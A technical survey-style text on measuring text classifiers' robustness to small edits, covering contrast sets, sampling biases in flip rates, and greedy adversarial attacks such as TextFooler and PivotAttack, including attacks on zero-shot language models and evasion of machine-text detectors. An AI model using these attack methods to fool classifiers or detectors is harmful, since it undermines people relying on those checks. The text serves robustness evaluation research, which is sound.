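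In fake-news classification, whether a small edit changes the correct label depends on what the label describes. If it describes the reliability or style of a whole article, two edits to a SatNews article of average length (385 words) will rarely change it. If it describes whether a particular claim is true, one word is enough to change it, such as the "not" in "the minister has not resigned".

### Why ordinary data rarely show the problem

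*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that no single word should reveal the label in a task that truly tests language understanding. "Amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. If meaning comes from combinations of words, a small edit to a combination will often change the correct answer.

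Gardner and colleagues studied what happens when people make small edits to existing texts and relabel them. If the edits met strong independence assumptions, which they say real edits don't, the practical way to break the link between single words and labels would be to reverse the label about half the time. For the median word in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the label had changed in 43% of the edited questions containing that word. In the edited IMDb film reviews, the label had changed every time. These rates reflect the edits people chose to make, so they don't estimate how often a random edit changes the correct label.

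An ordinary collection of texts seldom contains both members of a pair such as "the film was good" and "the film was not good". For comparison, among a million rows of 100 binary digits drawn uniformly at random, the expected number of pairs that differ in exactly one digit is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Language is far less random, but pairs that differ by only a small edit are still rare. The training data therefore do not establish how often a small edit changes the correct label, and a learning method that favours simple rules may learn one whose output changes too rarely.

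Hahn and colleagues found that LSTMs, an older type of neural network for sequences, learn functions of low sensitivity more easily. When trained to reproduce artificial functions of 7, 10 or 15 binary digits, LSTMs learned those of low sensitivity perfectly, but after 100,000 training steps they did little better than chance on those of high sensitivity. Pretraining on large amounts of text seems to help with high sensitivity. Across the real tasks, simple models beat guessing the most common label by a smaller margin when sensitivity was high, but RoBERTa, a pretrained model, showed no such pattern.

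A test set drawn from the same source as the training data has the same gaps, so a model can have high accuracy on it and still be excessively stable, meaning that it keeps its prediction when a small edit changes the correct answer. A stability test that includes such edits counts these errors as successes.

### Models that keep an answer they should change

Image researchers described this failure early. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that deep networks overreact to changes that don't matter to the task and also ignore a wide range of changes that do. They attributed this insensitivity partly to the standard training objective, which doesn't encourage a network to use all the relevant evidence. Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that, compared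 with classifiers without such training, image classifiers trained to withstand small changes were more prone to ignoring changes that matter.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the finding to classifiers with mathematical guarantees. They made small changes to images that altered the class human labellers assigned but stayed within the region where the classifier's prediction was proven not to change. The proof was sound, so the classifier kept its original prediction, which was now wrong. The same problem occurs in text. If a classifier correctly labels "The film was good" as positive and has a certified radius of one word edit there, it must also label "The film was not good" as positive.

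*Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) distinguishes "fickle" models, which change their answer too easily, from "obstinate" models, which keep their answer even when the meaning of the text has changed. It proposes a training method to counter both problems and notes that obstinacy has been studied less. It cites 2018 work in which researchers deleted words one at a time until a text looked like nonsense to people, yet the model kept its original prediction with high confidence.

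Contrast sets, introduced by Matt Gardner and colleagues in 2020, directly test whether a model changes its label when a small edit changes the correct one. People make small, meaningful edits to a test example and record the new correct label. Counting a pair as correct only when the model labels both texts correctly exposes a model that misses these changes. If each pair contains one positive and one negative text, a sentiment model that never changes its label within a pair gets 50% of the individual texts right but no pair entirely right.

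Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, looked for the same behaviour in large language models, using code generation rather than classification. They took 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and edited the descriptions in up to ten cumulative steps. Six models wrote programs from the edited descriptions, and the programs were run on the tests for the original problems. One kind of edit swapped a decisive word, such as "max" for "min". A program that solves the altered problem should fail the original tests, but only 54% of the programs failed them.

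Even that figure probably overstates how often the models responded to the edits. It averages over as many as ten successive swaps and counts any failed test as a response, including failures from ordinary bugs. The models failed roughly 8% to 15% of the unaltered problems. The descriptive function name, which the edits left in place, partly explains why the models didn't respond to some swaps. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the name with a neutral word, the median share of programs that still passed the original tests after a swap fell from 46% to 34%.

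They also deleted words, and report that 85% of programs still passed after the prompt had lost 90% of its text. But the paper elsewhere describes each step as removing 10% of the remaining words, which would leave about 35% after ten steps, so it is unclear how much was deleted. It is also debatable whether passing is a fault here, since a programmer who recognises a famous problem from its title might reasonably solve it.

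Edits of equal size can also have unequal effects because a model knows one original better than another. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, generated new versions of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, by changing numbers, names and wording while a program computed the new answers. Sixteen models attempted the originals and the new versions:

| Source | Average size of change | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on new versions | Loss in points |
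|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.28 | 84.5% | 70.3% | 14.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.30 | 79.2% | 72.1% | 7.1 |

The changes were about the same size, but the loss was twice as large for the 2024 problems. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, since the 2024 problems had circulated for longer. As support, they report a loss of only 1.0 point on a comparably hard but much less widely used set of problems. One model solved a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon, then failed on a 12-sided figure because it checked only the cases that were enough for the octagon.

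This evidence is limited because each year supplied only 30 original problems. The measure of edit size also averages the relative change in the numbers with the Levenshtein distance as a share of the text's length, so two edits with equal scores can have different edit distances. Still, the result undercuts the assumption that edits of equal size make equally hard tests.

### What testers can do about it, and at what cost

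Many testers allow only synonyms as replacements. This rules out inserting "not" and, if the synonym list is accurate, replacing "good" with "bad". It also rules out all other insertions and deletions, so the test no longer covers stray or missing words. The lists can be faulty because, as La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out, programs often choose replacements by how close words are in a model's numerical representation, where "good" and "bad" can be close because they occur in similar contexts. Swapping synonyms also can't produce most paraphrases, so a model that handles "the film was nice" may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller".

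Another option is to have people check whether each altered text keeps its label. Such checks are needed because, in a study of existing perturbation methods cited by Wang and colleagues, a significant portion of the altered texts had a different correct label or divided the human raters. But annotators don't always agree. When Hahn and colleagues asked two or three people to label each altered text, a single annotator matched the most common answer about 87% to 92% of the time on film reviews and 79% of the time on RTE. People are also slow. They can review a few hundred perturbations found by an attack, but not the 1.8 trillion texts that a proof may cover.

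A model can check far more texts than people can, but it may make the same kind of error that the test is meant to find. In the same experiment, RoBERTa agreed with the most common human label on 80% to 85% of altered film reviews and on 72% of the RTE texts. Other automatic checks compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent whole texts inside a model. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested whether embeddings change more after edits that change the meaning than after edits that keep it. They did for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but for only 20% to 30% of short queries chosen to be difficult. This result comes from one company preprint that didn't test classifiers, but it suggests that such checks may be weakest on short texts, where one word matters most. A stricter check also discards more of an attack's successes, so the measured success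 rate depends on the check's settings.

Testers can also choose a task whose label depends on the whole text, such as the topic of a long article. Most small edits then leave the correct label unchanged, which makes the robustness figures easier to interpret. However, these figures provide little evidence about robustness in sentiment, entailment or any other task where a single word can decide the answer. A model that only counts topical keywords may also appear very robust.

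La Malfa and Kwiatkowska prefer to replace the premise that a small edit leaves the correct label unchanged. Their "semantic robustness" starts from a linguistic rule, such as negating the verdict of a review, and generates texts whose correct labels are known. A model passes if its average accuracy on those texts is at most a small margin τ below its ordinary accuracy. It can therefore pass by changing its answer when the rule changes the correct label. The method is laborious because someone has to write templates or check generated sentences for each rule, and the result covers only the rules tested. It also doesn't give a single distance that readers can compare across texts.

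Finally, a tester can keep edit distance as a stand-in for change of meaning and say so openly. The guarantee that Huang and colleagues seek in AdaptDel, f(z) = f(x) throughout the edit ball, doesn't mention the correct label, so an edit that changes that label doesn't make the guarantee false. However, a larger radius is then better only until it reaches the nearest text with a different correct label, and finding that text takes human judgement. A tester could ask a few people to reverse the correct label of each text with as few edits as possible. Hahn and colleagues gave their participants a similar task, without counting edits. If someone succeeds in three edits, and the classifier's prediction for the original text is correct with a certified radius of 3 or more for the same allowed edits, then the classifier must mislabel the edited text.

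## Stability under random and everyday edits

Most changes to real texts happen without an attacker, as when people mistype words, leave out small ones or copy garbled text from scans. To estimate how such noise affects a classifier, a tester generates random perturbations and measures average stability, the share of perturbations that leave the label unchanged. The result depends heavily on how the tester generates the perturbations.

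### The sampling procedure

Suppose a tester wants the average stability of a topic classifier on short news items at k = 1, 2 and 3. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the operations and the source of new words, such as a full vocabulary or a list of synonyms.
2. Choose k directly, or choose a share of the words and convert it to a whole number for each text.
3. Draw distinct positions at random, and a new word for each insertion or substitution.
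4. Compute the edit distance between the original and the finished text.
5. Run the classifier on both texts and record whether the labels differ.
6. Group the results by the computed distance and average the flip rates of the individual texts at each k.

The fourth step is still needed when the positions are distinct, because deleting "film" and inserting "movie" in its place takes two edits but gives a text at distance 1 from the original.

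Most of the bias comes from the third step. For example, a program may replace only words that have a listed synonym. If it also skips very common words, as many do, it may never change "not".

### How the sampling rule changes the result

With the same classifier, text, allowed edits and k, the flip rate can depend on how the edits are sampled. A uniform draw gives every text in the edit ball the same chance. Suppose a classifier changes its label for "the film was good" only when "good" is deleted. A uniform draw from the other texts within distance 1 produces "the film was" once in 452,381 tries on average, a flip rate of about 0.0002%. Many programs instead pick one of the three operations with equal probability and then a position. They delete "good" one time in 12 on average, a flip rate of 8.3%.

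Most texts drawn uniformly from those within the allowed edit distance are nonsense at the maximum distance, such as "the film toothpaste good". How often these texts change the classifier's label is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary mistakes would.

Programs that imitate typing errors or swap synonyms produce more natural texts but reach only a small fraction of the texts within a given edit distance. With eight synonyms per word, a program can reach only about one in 39 million of the texts within two word substitutions of a 38-word item. A stability of 99% under that program applies only to the texts it can reach.

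### What counts as a flip

The term "flip rate" doesn't always refer to labels. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared BERT and RoBERTa with four much larger language models on news topics and film reviews. They swapped or deleted characters, replaced words with synonyms, deleted words and shuffled neighbouring words, changing 5%, 10% or 20% of the characters or words each time. They also translated texts into German and back.

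Their main flip rate concerns explanations. To explain a prediction, they removed each word in turn and measured how far the model's confidence in its label fell. The word with the largest fall counted as the explanation, and a flip meant that a different word came top after the perturbation. They report label consistency separately, and subtracting it from 100% gives the last column here:

| Model | Top explanation word changed | Label changed |
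|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5% | 0.8% |
| RoBERTa | 46.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 14.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 8B | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 11.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 70B | 8.3% | 1.5% |

BERT and RoBERTa have the least stable explanations but the most stable labels. A reader who mistook the first column for label changes would overestimate BERT's label changes by a factor of about 60 and prefer the wrong models. RoBERTa's 0.0% rate of label changes is surprising, since some of its texts had lost a fifth of their words. It may have given nearly every text the same label, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the models' accuracy on the unaltered texts, which would help check this.

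Their shares of words don't correspond to a fixed k either. They round the number of edited words down, so 5%, 10% and 20% mean 0, 1 and 3 words in a 15-word sentence, but 19, 38 and 77 in a 385-word article. At 5%, any text under 20 words gets no word edits, so its unchanged copy counts as stable. The published averages combine all three shares, so they can't be used to plot stability against k.

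### Equal flip rates, different losses of accuracy

Even when the flips concern labels, models with equal flip rates can lose different amounts of accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) gave four small language models 300 items: biomedical research questions, medical exam questions and tweets to sort by their stance on COVID-19 vaccines. In one test they added a false health claim to each prompt, with a notice that evidence didn't support it. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers. Qwen's accuracy fell 6 points, from 60% to 54%, and GPT-4.1-Nano's fell 8 points, from 66% to 58%.

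Zhao and Yang conclude that GPT-4.1-Nano changed more correct answers to wrong ones and that Qwen more often switched from one wrong answer to another. The totals don't establish this. Qwen had 18 fewer correct answers after the change, which could mean that 18 answers went from right to wrong and 40 from one wrong option to another. But 38 could equally have gone from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, in which case Qwen may have lost more correct answers than GPT-4.1-Nano. A table of all the transitions would show whether the conclusion is correct.

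The two losses also differ by only six items. Each loss has a standard error of about 1.4 to 2.5 points, depending on how many flips were between two wrong answers, so the sample is too small to establish that the models differ. Both losses are probably real, since each is more than twice its standard error. Zhao and Yang argue instead that the confidence intervals with and without the claim don't overlap, but the intervals they list do overlap for these two models.

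None of this measures stability under small edits. One of the added claims, "Natural immunity is always better than vaccine-induced immunity", puts the prompt eight word edits from the original, even without the notice. The claim also adds misleading content rather than noise. In a second test, Zhao and Yang replaced medical terms with everyday ones, which is closer to ordinary variation in wording. The change lowered Qwen's score by 1.3 points and did not lower GPT-4.1-Nano's.

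### Synonyms that change the answer

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B grade short answers to science questions, then altered the answers and compared the new grades with the original human ones. Synonym substitution lowered agreement with the human grades the most. Typing errors, simulated scanning errors and added filler words also lowered it, while paraphrases and added hyphens made little difference.

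Some of the substitutions, however, were not synonyms. One student had correctly written "The motor will go on". The program changed this to "The alarm will go off", and the model marked it wrong. Deng and colleagues agree with the new grade, so the fault is in the test, which counts the change from the original human grade as an error. In another answer, the program replaced 10 of 32 words and left phrases such as "none others them same materials". The model rejected that answer too, and its output attributed the word "quartz" to the student, though the answer does not contain it. This error is at least partly the model's fault, but a human grader might also have rejected the garbled answer. Because the measured drop includes such cases, it probably overstates how fragile the model is when the meaning stays the same.

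Zhang and colleagues found the opposite ranking. In their study, synonym replacement was among the mildest changes, altering the top explanation word in about 3% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa, while deleting words altered it in 83%. However, they measured a different outcome, and their program took replacements from a dictionary database and skipped words when it found no suitable candidate. Readers therefore cannot compare two results knowing only that both used "synonym substitution".

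### Harmless-looking edits that flip answers

In *perturber*, Tran (2026) tries to remove this ambiguity with a public tool that defines 68 changes to a text and applies them one at a time. Most of the changes produce identical output when the input, settings and random seed are the same, so two research groups can test the same edit. Tran also used a language model to check whether the changes preserved meaning. All the formatting changes passed, but only 74% of the word-level ones did. These rates are rough because the test used only six input texts.

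The paper includes twelve cases in which a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, then chose a wrong option after the question was edited but the options were not. The edits included a typo, a doubled space and a swap of easily confused words, such as "their" and "there". A second model judged that each edited question still meant the same. Tran presents the cases as illustrations from a larger study in progress. All twelve were selected because the answer flipped, so they show that such flips happen, but not how often.

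The same study provides one informative count. Swapping easily confused words left each model's accuracy almost unchanged, yet around fifty answers changed on each.

The doubled space also exposes a gap in counting by words. The sequence of words is unchanged, so the word-level distance is 0, although the character-level distance is 1. A tester who groups results by word distance would have to record a flip at k = 0. (A typo can cause the reverse problem, since it may count as several edits in a model's own tokens.)

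### A worked case of grouping by edit rate

Detectors of machine-written text are classifiers with two labels, "human" and "machine". Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, tested seven of them on RAID, a benchmark that supplies eleven altered versions of each machine-written text. They measured each alteration by its edit rate:

edit rate = Levenshtein distance / length of the longer text

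The unit is a token of the language model Falcon, and dividing by length allows short and long texts to share a scale. They sorted the altered texts into four ranges of edit rate. For Binoculars, a detector that compares how predictable a text is to two related language models, the results were:

| Edit rate | Texts | Detected as machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5,149 | 80.0% |
| Above 0, up to 5% | 19,894 | 74.3% |
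| Above 5%, up to 10% | 4,682 | 82.8% |
| Above 10%, up to 20% | 7,137 | 60.9% |
| Above 20%, up to 50% | 3,490 | 57.9% |

The last column is the detection rate at a threshold meant to mislabel 5% of human-written texts. Subtracting this rate from one doesn't give the flip rate, because a text that the detector missed before any edits usually still counts as missed afterwards.

Detection is higher at 5–10% than for unaltered texts, which seems to suggest that moderate editing helps the detector. A more likely explanation is that the ranges contain different alterations:

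| Alteration | Median edit rate | Detected by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Added paragraph breaks | 5.1% | 79.3% |
| Added spaces | 12.4% | 70.1% |
| Synonyms | 18.3% | 43.6% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 61.3% | 80.8% |

Many of the texts with edit rates of 5–10% have added paragraph breaks, which barely lower detection. Most texts in the next range have added spaces or synonym substitutions. A mix of three texts with added spaces to every two with synonyms would give a detection rate of 59.5%, close to the observed 60.9%. Much of the drop between the two ranges therefore comes from the change to alterations that lower detection more. Paraphrases change far more tokens than synonym substitutions do but leave detection intact. About 80% of them have edit rates above 50%, so they appear in none of the ranges.

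A tester can avoid this mixing by reporting each alteration separately within each range, or by applying the same kind of edit to the same texts at several rates. Li and colleagues did the latter in a second experiment, replacing set shares of machine-written texts with human passages. On average over nine combinations of dataset and language model, Binoculars detected 92.0% of the unaltered texts. With 20% of the tokens replaced, it detected 58.8% when the human passages were in random places and 65.3% when they were all at the end. The same edit rate therefore reduced detection by different amounts, although position wasn't the only difference, because the end passages were also chosen to be hard for the language model to predict.

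### Edits outside the text a model reads

Many models process only the beginning of a long text. The detectors that Li and colleagues tested on RAID process at most 512 tokens. An edit after that point increases the edit distance between the full texts but can't affect the prediction.

Two of the alterations in RAID often push texts past the detector's limit by greatly increasing the number of tokens. One replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, and the other inserts invisible characters between letters. With these alterations, 87.3% and 99.4% of texts exceeded the limit, compared with 5.2% of the originals. In almost all of these cases, the distance between the full texts was larger than the distance between the parts the detector processed. Li and colleagues calculated their edit rates from the processed parts, so edits beyond the limit didn't inflate the ranges above.

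Ignoring the input length limit makes a classifier look too stable. Suppose a classifier reads only the first 300 words of a 385-word article and a tester substitutes one word at random. In 22% of draws, the edit falls in the last 85 words and can't change the label. Deleting a word near the start moves the 301st word into the part the classifier reads, so one edit to the article usually becomes two edits to the classifier's input. Inserting a word there pushes the 300th word out, which could matter if that word completes the verdict of a review. The tester can compute the distance on only the part the classifier reads, or use only texts that stay within the limit before and after editing.

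### From flip rates to expected behaviour

Average stability is most useful when the tester knows how often each number of edits occurs in practice. Let P(k) be the share of incoming texts that contain k errors and F(k) the flip rate at k for errors of that type. Then

expected share of changed labels = P(1)F(1) + P(2)F(2) + P(3)F(3) + …

Suppose a classifier's flip rates, the shares of texts whose labels change, are 1%, 3% and 8% at one, two and three typing errors. If 20% of messages contain one error, 8% contain two and 2% contain three, the errors change 0.6% of labels. If people write on phones and the shares of messages with errors rise to 30%, 20% and 10%, the figure becomes 1.7%. The tester can calculate this without running the classifier again, which a pooled flip rate wouldn't allow. The calculation assumes that texts with many errors otherwise resemble the test texts. It also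 counts all changed labels, and not all of them are wrong.

The flip rates don't hold for another source of edits. Li and colleagues tried to make detectors more robust by limiting how much any single token can contribute to the score. When human passages replaced 20% of the tokens in random places, this raised Binoculars' detection rate by 26.9 points. On RAID, the gain was less than one point in every range of edit rates, with the limits tuned separately for each range.

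They also do not apply when someone chooses edits for their effect, as a spammer does when testing each version of a message against the filter.

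## Stability under the worst edits an attack can find

A spammer who tests repeated versions of a message against a filter is carrying out an attack. Attack programs automate this, using the classifier's response to each version to choose the next one. They find edits that random sampling usually misses. On Xu and colleagues' news classifier, for example, random one-word substitutions change at most 9.1% of the correct labels, while their one-word attack changed 82.7%.

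### What a successful or failed attack proves

A single altered text with a different label proves that the classifier isn't stable at that distance, and anyone can check it by running the classifier once. A failed attack proves much less, because the search may have missed a flip that exists. If A(k) is the number of texts, out of N, that the classifier labels correctly and that the attack could not break within k edits, then

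RA(k) ≤ A(k) / N

where RA(k) is robust accuracy at k. A better attack can only lower this bound. Testers can also combine attacks by counting a text as stable only if all of them failed. The combined figure is at most the lowest single one, and probably well below it if the attacks break different texts. That seems likely, since Raina and Gales found little agreement between attack methods on which texts are easiest to attack.

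Papers often report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, but they don't all use the same denominator. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides the number of successful attacks by the number of test texts, while Xu and colleagues divide it by the number of correctly classified texts. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, a 60% success rate means a robust accuracy of at most 30% under the first definition (90 − 60) and 36% under the second (90 × 0.4).

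### How a greedy attack searches

Most word-level attacks are greedy, which means that they make whichever single change looks best at the moment and rarely reconsider it. TextFooler is a typical example. It needs the classifier's confidence scores, the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the labels, and works as follows:

1. Remove each word in turn and measure how far the probability of the correct label y falls. The influence of word wᵢ is I(wᵢ) = f(x)_y − f(x without wᵢ)_y, where f(x)_y is the probability of y for text x.
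2. Sort the words by influence.
3. For the most influential word, collect replacements with similar word embeddings.
4. Try each replacement, keep the one that lowers the probability most, and move to the next word.
5. Stop when the label changes.

TextFooler also rejects replacements that fail automatic checks of grammar and meaning. Its main advantage is speed. For a 38-word news item with 50 candidate replacements per word, a two-edit attack needs at most 139 runs of the classifier: one for the original, 38 to rank the words and 50 for each edited word. Trying every text within two substitutions would take 1,759,401 runs.

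### Pairs of edits that a greedy search misses

The shortcut fails when two edits change the label together but neither helps alone. Suppose a sentiment classifier assigns these probabilities:

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| a good and moving film | 0.90 |
| a decent and moving film | 0.91 |
| a good and touching film | 0.92 |
| a decent and touching film | 0.40 |

A greedy attack replaces "good" with "decent", finds that the probability has risen, and puts "good" back. It does the same with "touching". It never tries both changes together, so it misses a flip at distance 2.

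The ranking can also mislead the search. If either "good" or "moving" is enough for a positive label, removing only one barely lowers that label's probability. Both words then rank low, and the attack edits other words instead.

Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, criticise attacks that score words independently because they miss such combinations. Their own attack looks for a small set of words S that holds the prediction in place. It keeps the words in S, randomly masks others, and estimates how often the label survives:

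p_S = the probability that f(z) = f(x), where z is a random alteration of x that keeps every word in S

In the review "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" preserved the label more reliably than keeping any other single word, but fell short of the required threshold. Keeping both "great" and "character" met the threshold, so the attack targets those two words.

This reduces the blind spot but doesn't remove it. The set grows by one word at a time, which is itself a greedy search, and Liang and colleagues note that following several candidate sets at once could find better ones but would take more queries. Also, replacing a set of words that is enough to preserve a label doesn't necessarily change the label. If "good" and "moving" are each enough to keep the label positive, "good" alone passes the test, but the label stays positive when "good" is replaced because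 "moving" is still there. PivotAttack then continues with other words if it has queries left.

### The standard attacks and their edits

The best-known attacks differ in the edits they make:

| Attack | Edits | Word-level distance per step |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Replaces a word with a near synonym | 1 |
| BERT-Attack | Replaces a word with one that the language model BERT proposes for the context | 1 |
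| BAE | Replaces a word or inserts one next to it, also using BERT | 1 |
| CLARE | Replaces a word, inserts one, or merges two neighbours into one | 1 or 2 |
| DeepWordBug | Swaps, replaces, inserts or deletes characters | Usually 1 per altered word |
| Charmer | Replaces, inserts or deletes characters | Usually 1 per altered word |

The number of steps an attack takes can differ from the edit distance. CLARE can merge "was good" into "excelled" in one step, but this involves two edits, a deletion and a substitution. Three typing errors in one word count as a single word substitution. Attacks with the same name can also make different edits. For example, Raina and Gales used the version of BAE that replaces words, while Huang and colleagues' CERT-ED experiments used the version that inserts them.

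Most of these attacks date from 2018 to 2021, but researchers still use them to test new defences. In the AdaptDel experiments, Huang and colleagues ran five of them on 200 IMDB film reviews. AdaptDel classifies many copies of a text with words randomly deleted and returns the most common label. FreeLB, which they included for comparison, trains a classifier on small disturbances to its word embeddings. The classifiers' accuracy was:

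| Attack | FreeLB | AdaptDel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 86.0–89.0% |
| CLARE | 73.5% | 66.5% |
| BAE | 73.0% | 66.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 48.5% | 54.0% |
| TextFooler | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 6.0% | 57.5% |

A tester who used only CLARE or BAE would have preferred FreeLB, which BERT-Attack breaks almost completely. If the allowed edits include everything these five attacks can do, robust accuracy is at most 6.0% for FreeLB and 48.5% for AdaptDel. These upper bounds don't prove that AdaptDel is more robust, because a stronger attack might push its accuracy below 6%. A proof would require a lower bound above 6.0% for AdaptDel.

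CLARE can replace, insert and merge words, yet it changed FreeLB's predictions on far fewer reviews than BERT-Attack did. Either it applies stricter conditions to the altered text or its search ended too early. Stopping early can make a result meaningless. In the CERT-ED experiments, every CLARE attack on the two defended classifiers ran out of time on the long SatNews articles. Huang and colleagues counted these attacks as failures, so the classifiers' robust accuracies, 93.2% and 91.2%, equal their ordinary accuracies.

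### Language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify texts without training for the task, which is called zero-shot classification. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes a setup in which the user supplies an instruction and the text, the model answers in words, and a program converts the answer into a label. If an attacker sees only the label, TextFooler can't rank words by how much the label's probability falls when each one is deleted.

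Several attacks that use only the classifier's predicted labels start from a heavily altered text whose label has already changed, then restore original words for as long as the label stays changed. The final distance is only an upper bound on the minimal flip distance. The process can stop at a text where restoring any single word brings back the old label, even though a different, smaller set of edits would also change the label.

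PivotAttack starts from the original text instead. Liang and colleagues tested it on two zero-shot language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 3, and on a version of Qwen trained for the task. They report that the zero-shot models were highly vulnerable, that the trained model was more robust, and that PivotAttack was also the most effective attack against the trained model.

Another approach, called a transfer attack, finds harmful edits on one model and tries them on another. *SEP-Attack* (2026) uses this method against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5. It also had a 97.9% success rate on IMDB reviews against a BERT classifier protected by a defence called SHIELD. The language models in both studies are far less capable than the leading ones of 2026, so the results may not apply to those.

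In the CERT-ED transfer tests, Huang and colleagues kept only altered texts that had already fooled the undefended classifier. That classifier's robust accuracy on these texts is therefore 0% by construction, and the gap between it and a defended model partly reflects how they chose the texts.

Newer designs are not clearly more robust among smaller classifiers. *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used an attack that finds influential words and replaces them only if an entailment model rates the meaning as unchanged. DistilBERT, BERT, DeBERTa-v3 and RoBERTa all scored between 0.700 and 0.717 for robustness, and DeBERTa-v3, the newest of the four, came third.

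### From attack results to a curve over k

A tester can draw a curve over k by searching for a flip within k edits, separately for each k. It takes less computation to run the attack until the label changes and record the edit distance at that point. This distance is never smaller than the minimal flip distance and is often larger, because the attack may have made unnecessary edits.

Suppose TextFooler attacks the review "a superb, funny and warm film". It ranks "superb" first, then "funny", then "warm", and the best available synonyms have these effects:

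| Edit | Probability of "positive" afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| superb → excellent | 0.85 |
| funny → amusing | 0.75 |
| warm → tender | 0.30 |

The label changes after the third edit, so the tester records a distance of 3. If the edits' effects add up, replacing only "warm" would have lowered the probability to 0.45 and changed the label at distance 1. The ranking put "warm" last because it measures the effect of deleting a word, which can differ from the effect of the best replacement. This review therefore wrongly counts as stable at k = 1 and k = 2 on the resulting curve.

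The tester can correct for this with little compute by undoing unnecessary edits after the label flips. Here the tester can restore "superb" and then "funny" while the label stays negative, which leaves a distance of 1. This doesn't help if the smallest set of edits that flips the label includes words the attack never changed.

Fixing k in advance doesn't solve the problem by itself. The same attack limited to one edit would replace "superb", fail to change the label and stop. Running it separately at every k would produce the same curve as the recorded distances. The results improve only if the tester searches more thoroughly at small k. At k = 1, a 38-word text with 50 candidate replacements per word has 1,900 altered versions, which a classifier that handles 1,000 texts a second can check in about two seconds. If none of them changes the label, the text is proven stable against those replacements.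 At k = 2, the same check takes about half an hour per text. A practical curve could therefore be exact at k = 1 and show upper bounds from attacks at larger k.

Raina and Gales tried to avoid repeated searches by training a small network to predict which texts an attack could get misclassified with a small change. They measured the size of a change mainly by how much it altered the meaning, rather than by the number of edits. The network worked on a classifier that was not used in its training, but it failed to identify texts vulnerable to other attack methods. A text's recorded distance depends on the attack as well as the classifier.

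### Averages that leave out the texts that resisted

Many papers summarise distance as the mean share of words changed. Liang and colleagues define the share for a text of L words as

Pert(X, X′) = (number of positions where X and X′ have different words) / L

This is the Hamming distance divided by the length, so it applies only to substitutions. The mean usually covers successful attacks alone, since a failed attack has no final text to measure. That can make the more robust of two models look weaker. Suppose an attack on 100 texts of 20 words each has these results:

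| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Texts broken with 1 edit | 50 | 50 |
| Texts broken with 5 edits | 50 | 0 |
| Texts that resisted | 0 | 50 |
| Mean share of words changed | 15% | 5% |
| Share of texts unbroken at k = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Share of texts unbroken at k = 5 | 0% | 50% |

Model D does at least as well as Model C at every k. The mean number of edits needed to break it is lower only because the calculation leaves out its 50 most resistant texts, which a curve over k includes.

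A limit on the share of changed words doesn't always correspond to a single k either. PivotAttack allows a larger share while it has many queries left and tightens the limit as they run out, so successful attacks on texts of equal length can be subject to different limits.

### Distorted confidence scores

An attack guided by confidence scores can also fail because the scores contain no useful signal. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a change that leaves every predicted label the same.

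A classifier computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. With two labels and raw scores a and b, the probability of the label with score a is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T))

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose the gap a − b is 4, and removing a word reduces it to 3. At T = 1, the probability falls from 98.2% to 95.3%, so the attack can tell that the word matters. At T = 0.1, both probabilities differ from 1 by less than 10⁻¹³, and a computer that stores about seven digits rounds both to exactly 1. The word now appears to have no influence. The label depends only on which raw score is higher, so it stays the same at any positive temperature.

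Raina and colleagues applied this to DeBERTa, a pretrained language model that they had trained on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They ran each attack with its default conditions rather than at a fixed k. The last column shows accuracy after they corrected the temperature for the search:

| Attack | Original model | Overconfident version | Overconfident version, corrected search |
|---|---|---|---|
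| None | 88.96% | 88.96% | 88.96% |
| BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% |
| TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% |

The original and overconfident versions agree on the label of every possible text, so their true robust accuracies are identical at every k. TextFooler's results for the two still differ by 36.5 percentage points, entirely because of its search.

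To see why, Raina and colleagues compared how TextFooler ranked the words for the two versions. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order. With two labels and exact arithmetic, the order would not change, because P always rises with the gap between the raw scores. Rounding therefore probably explains much of the disruption.

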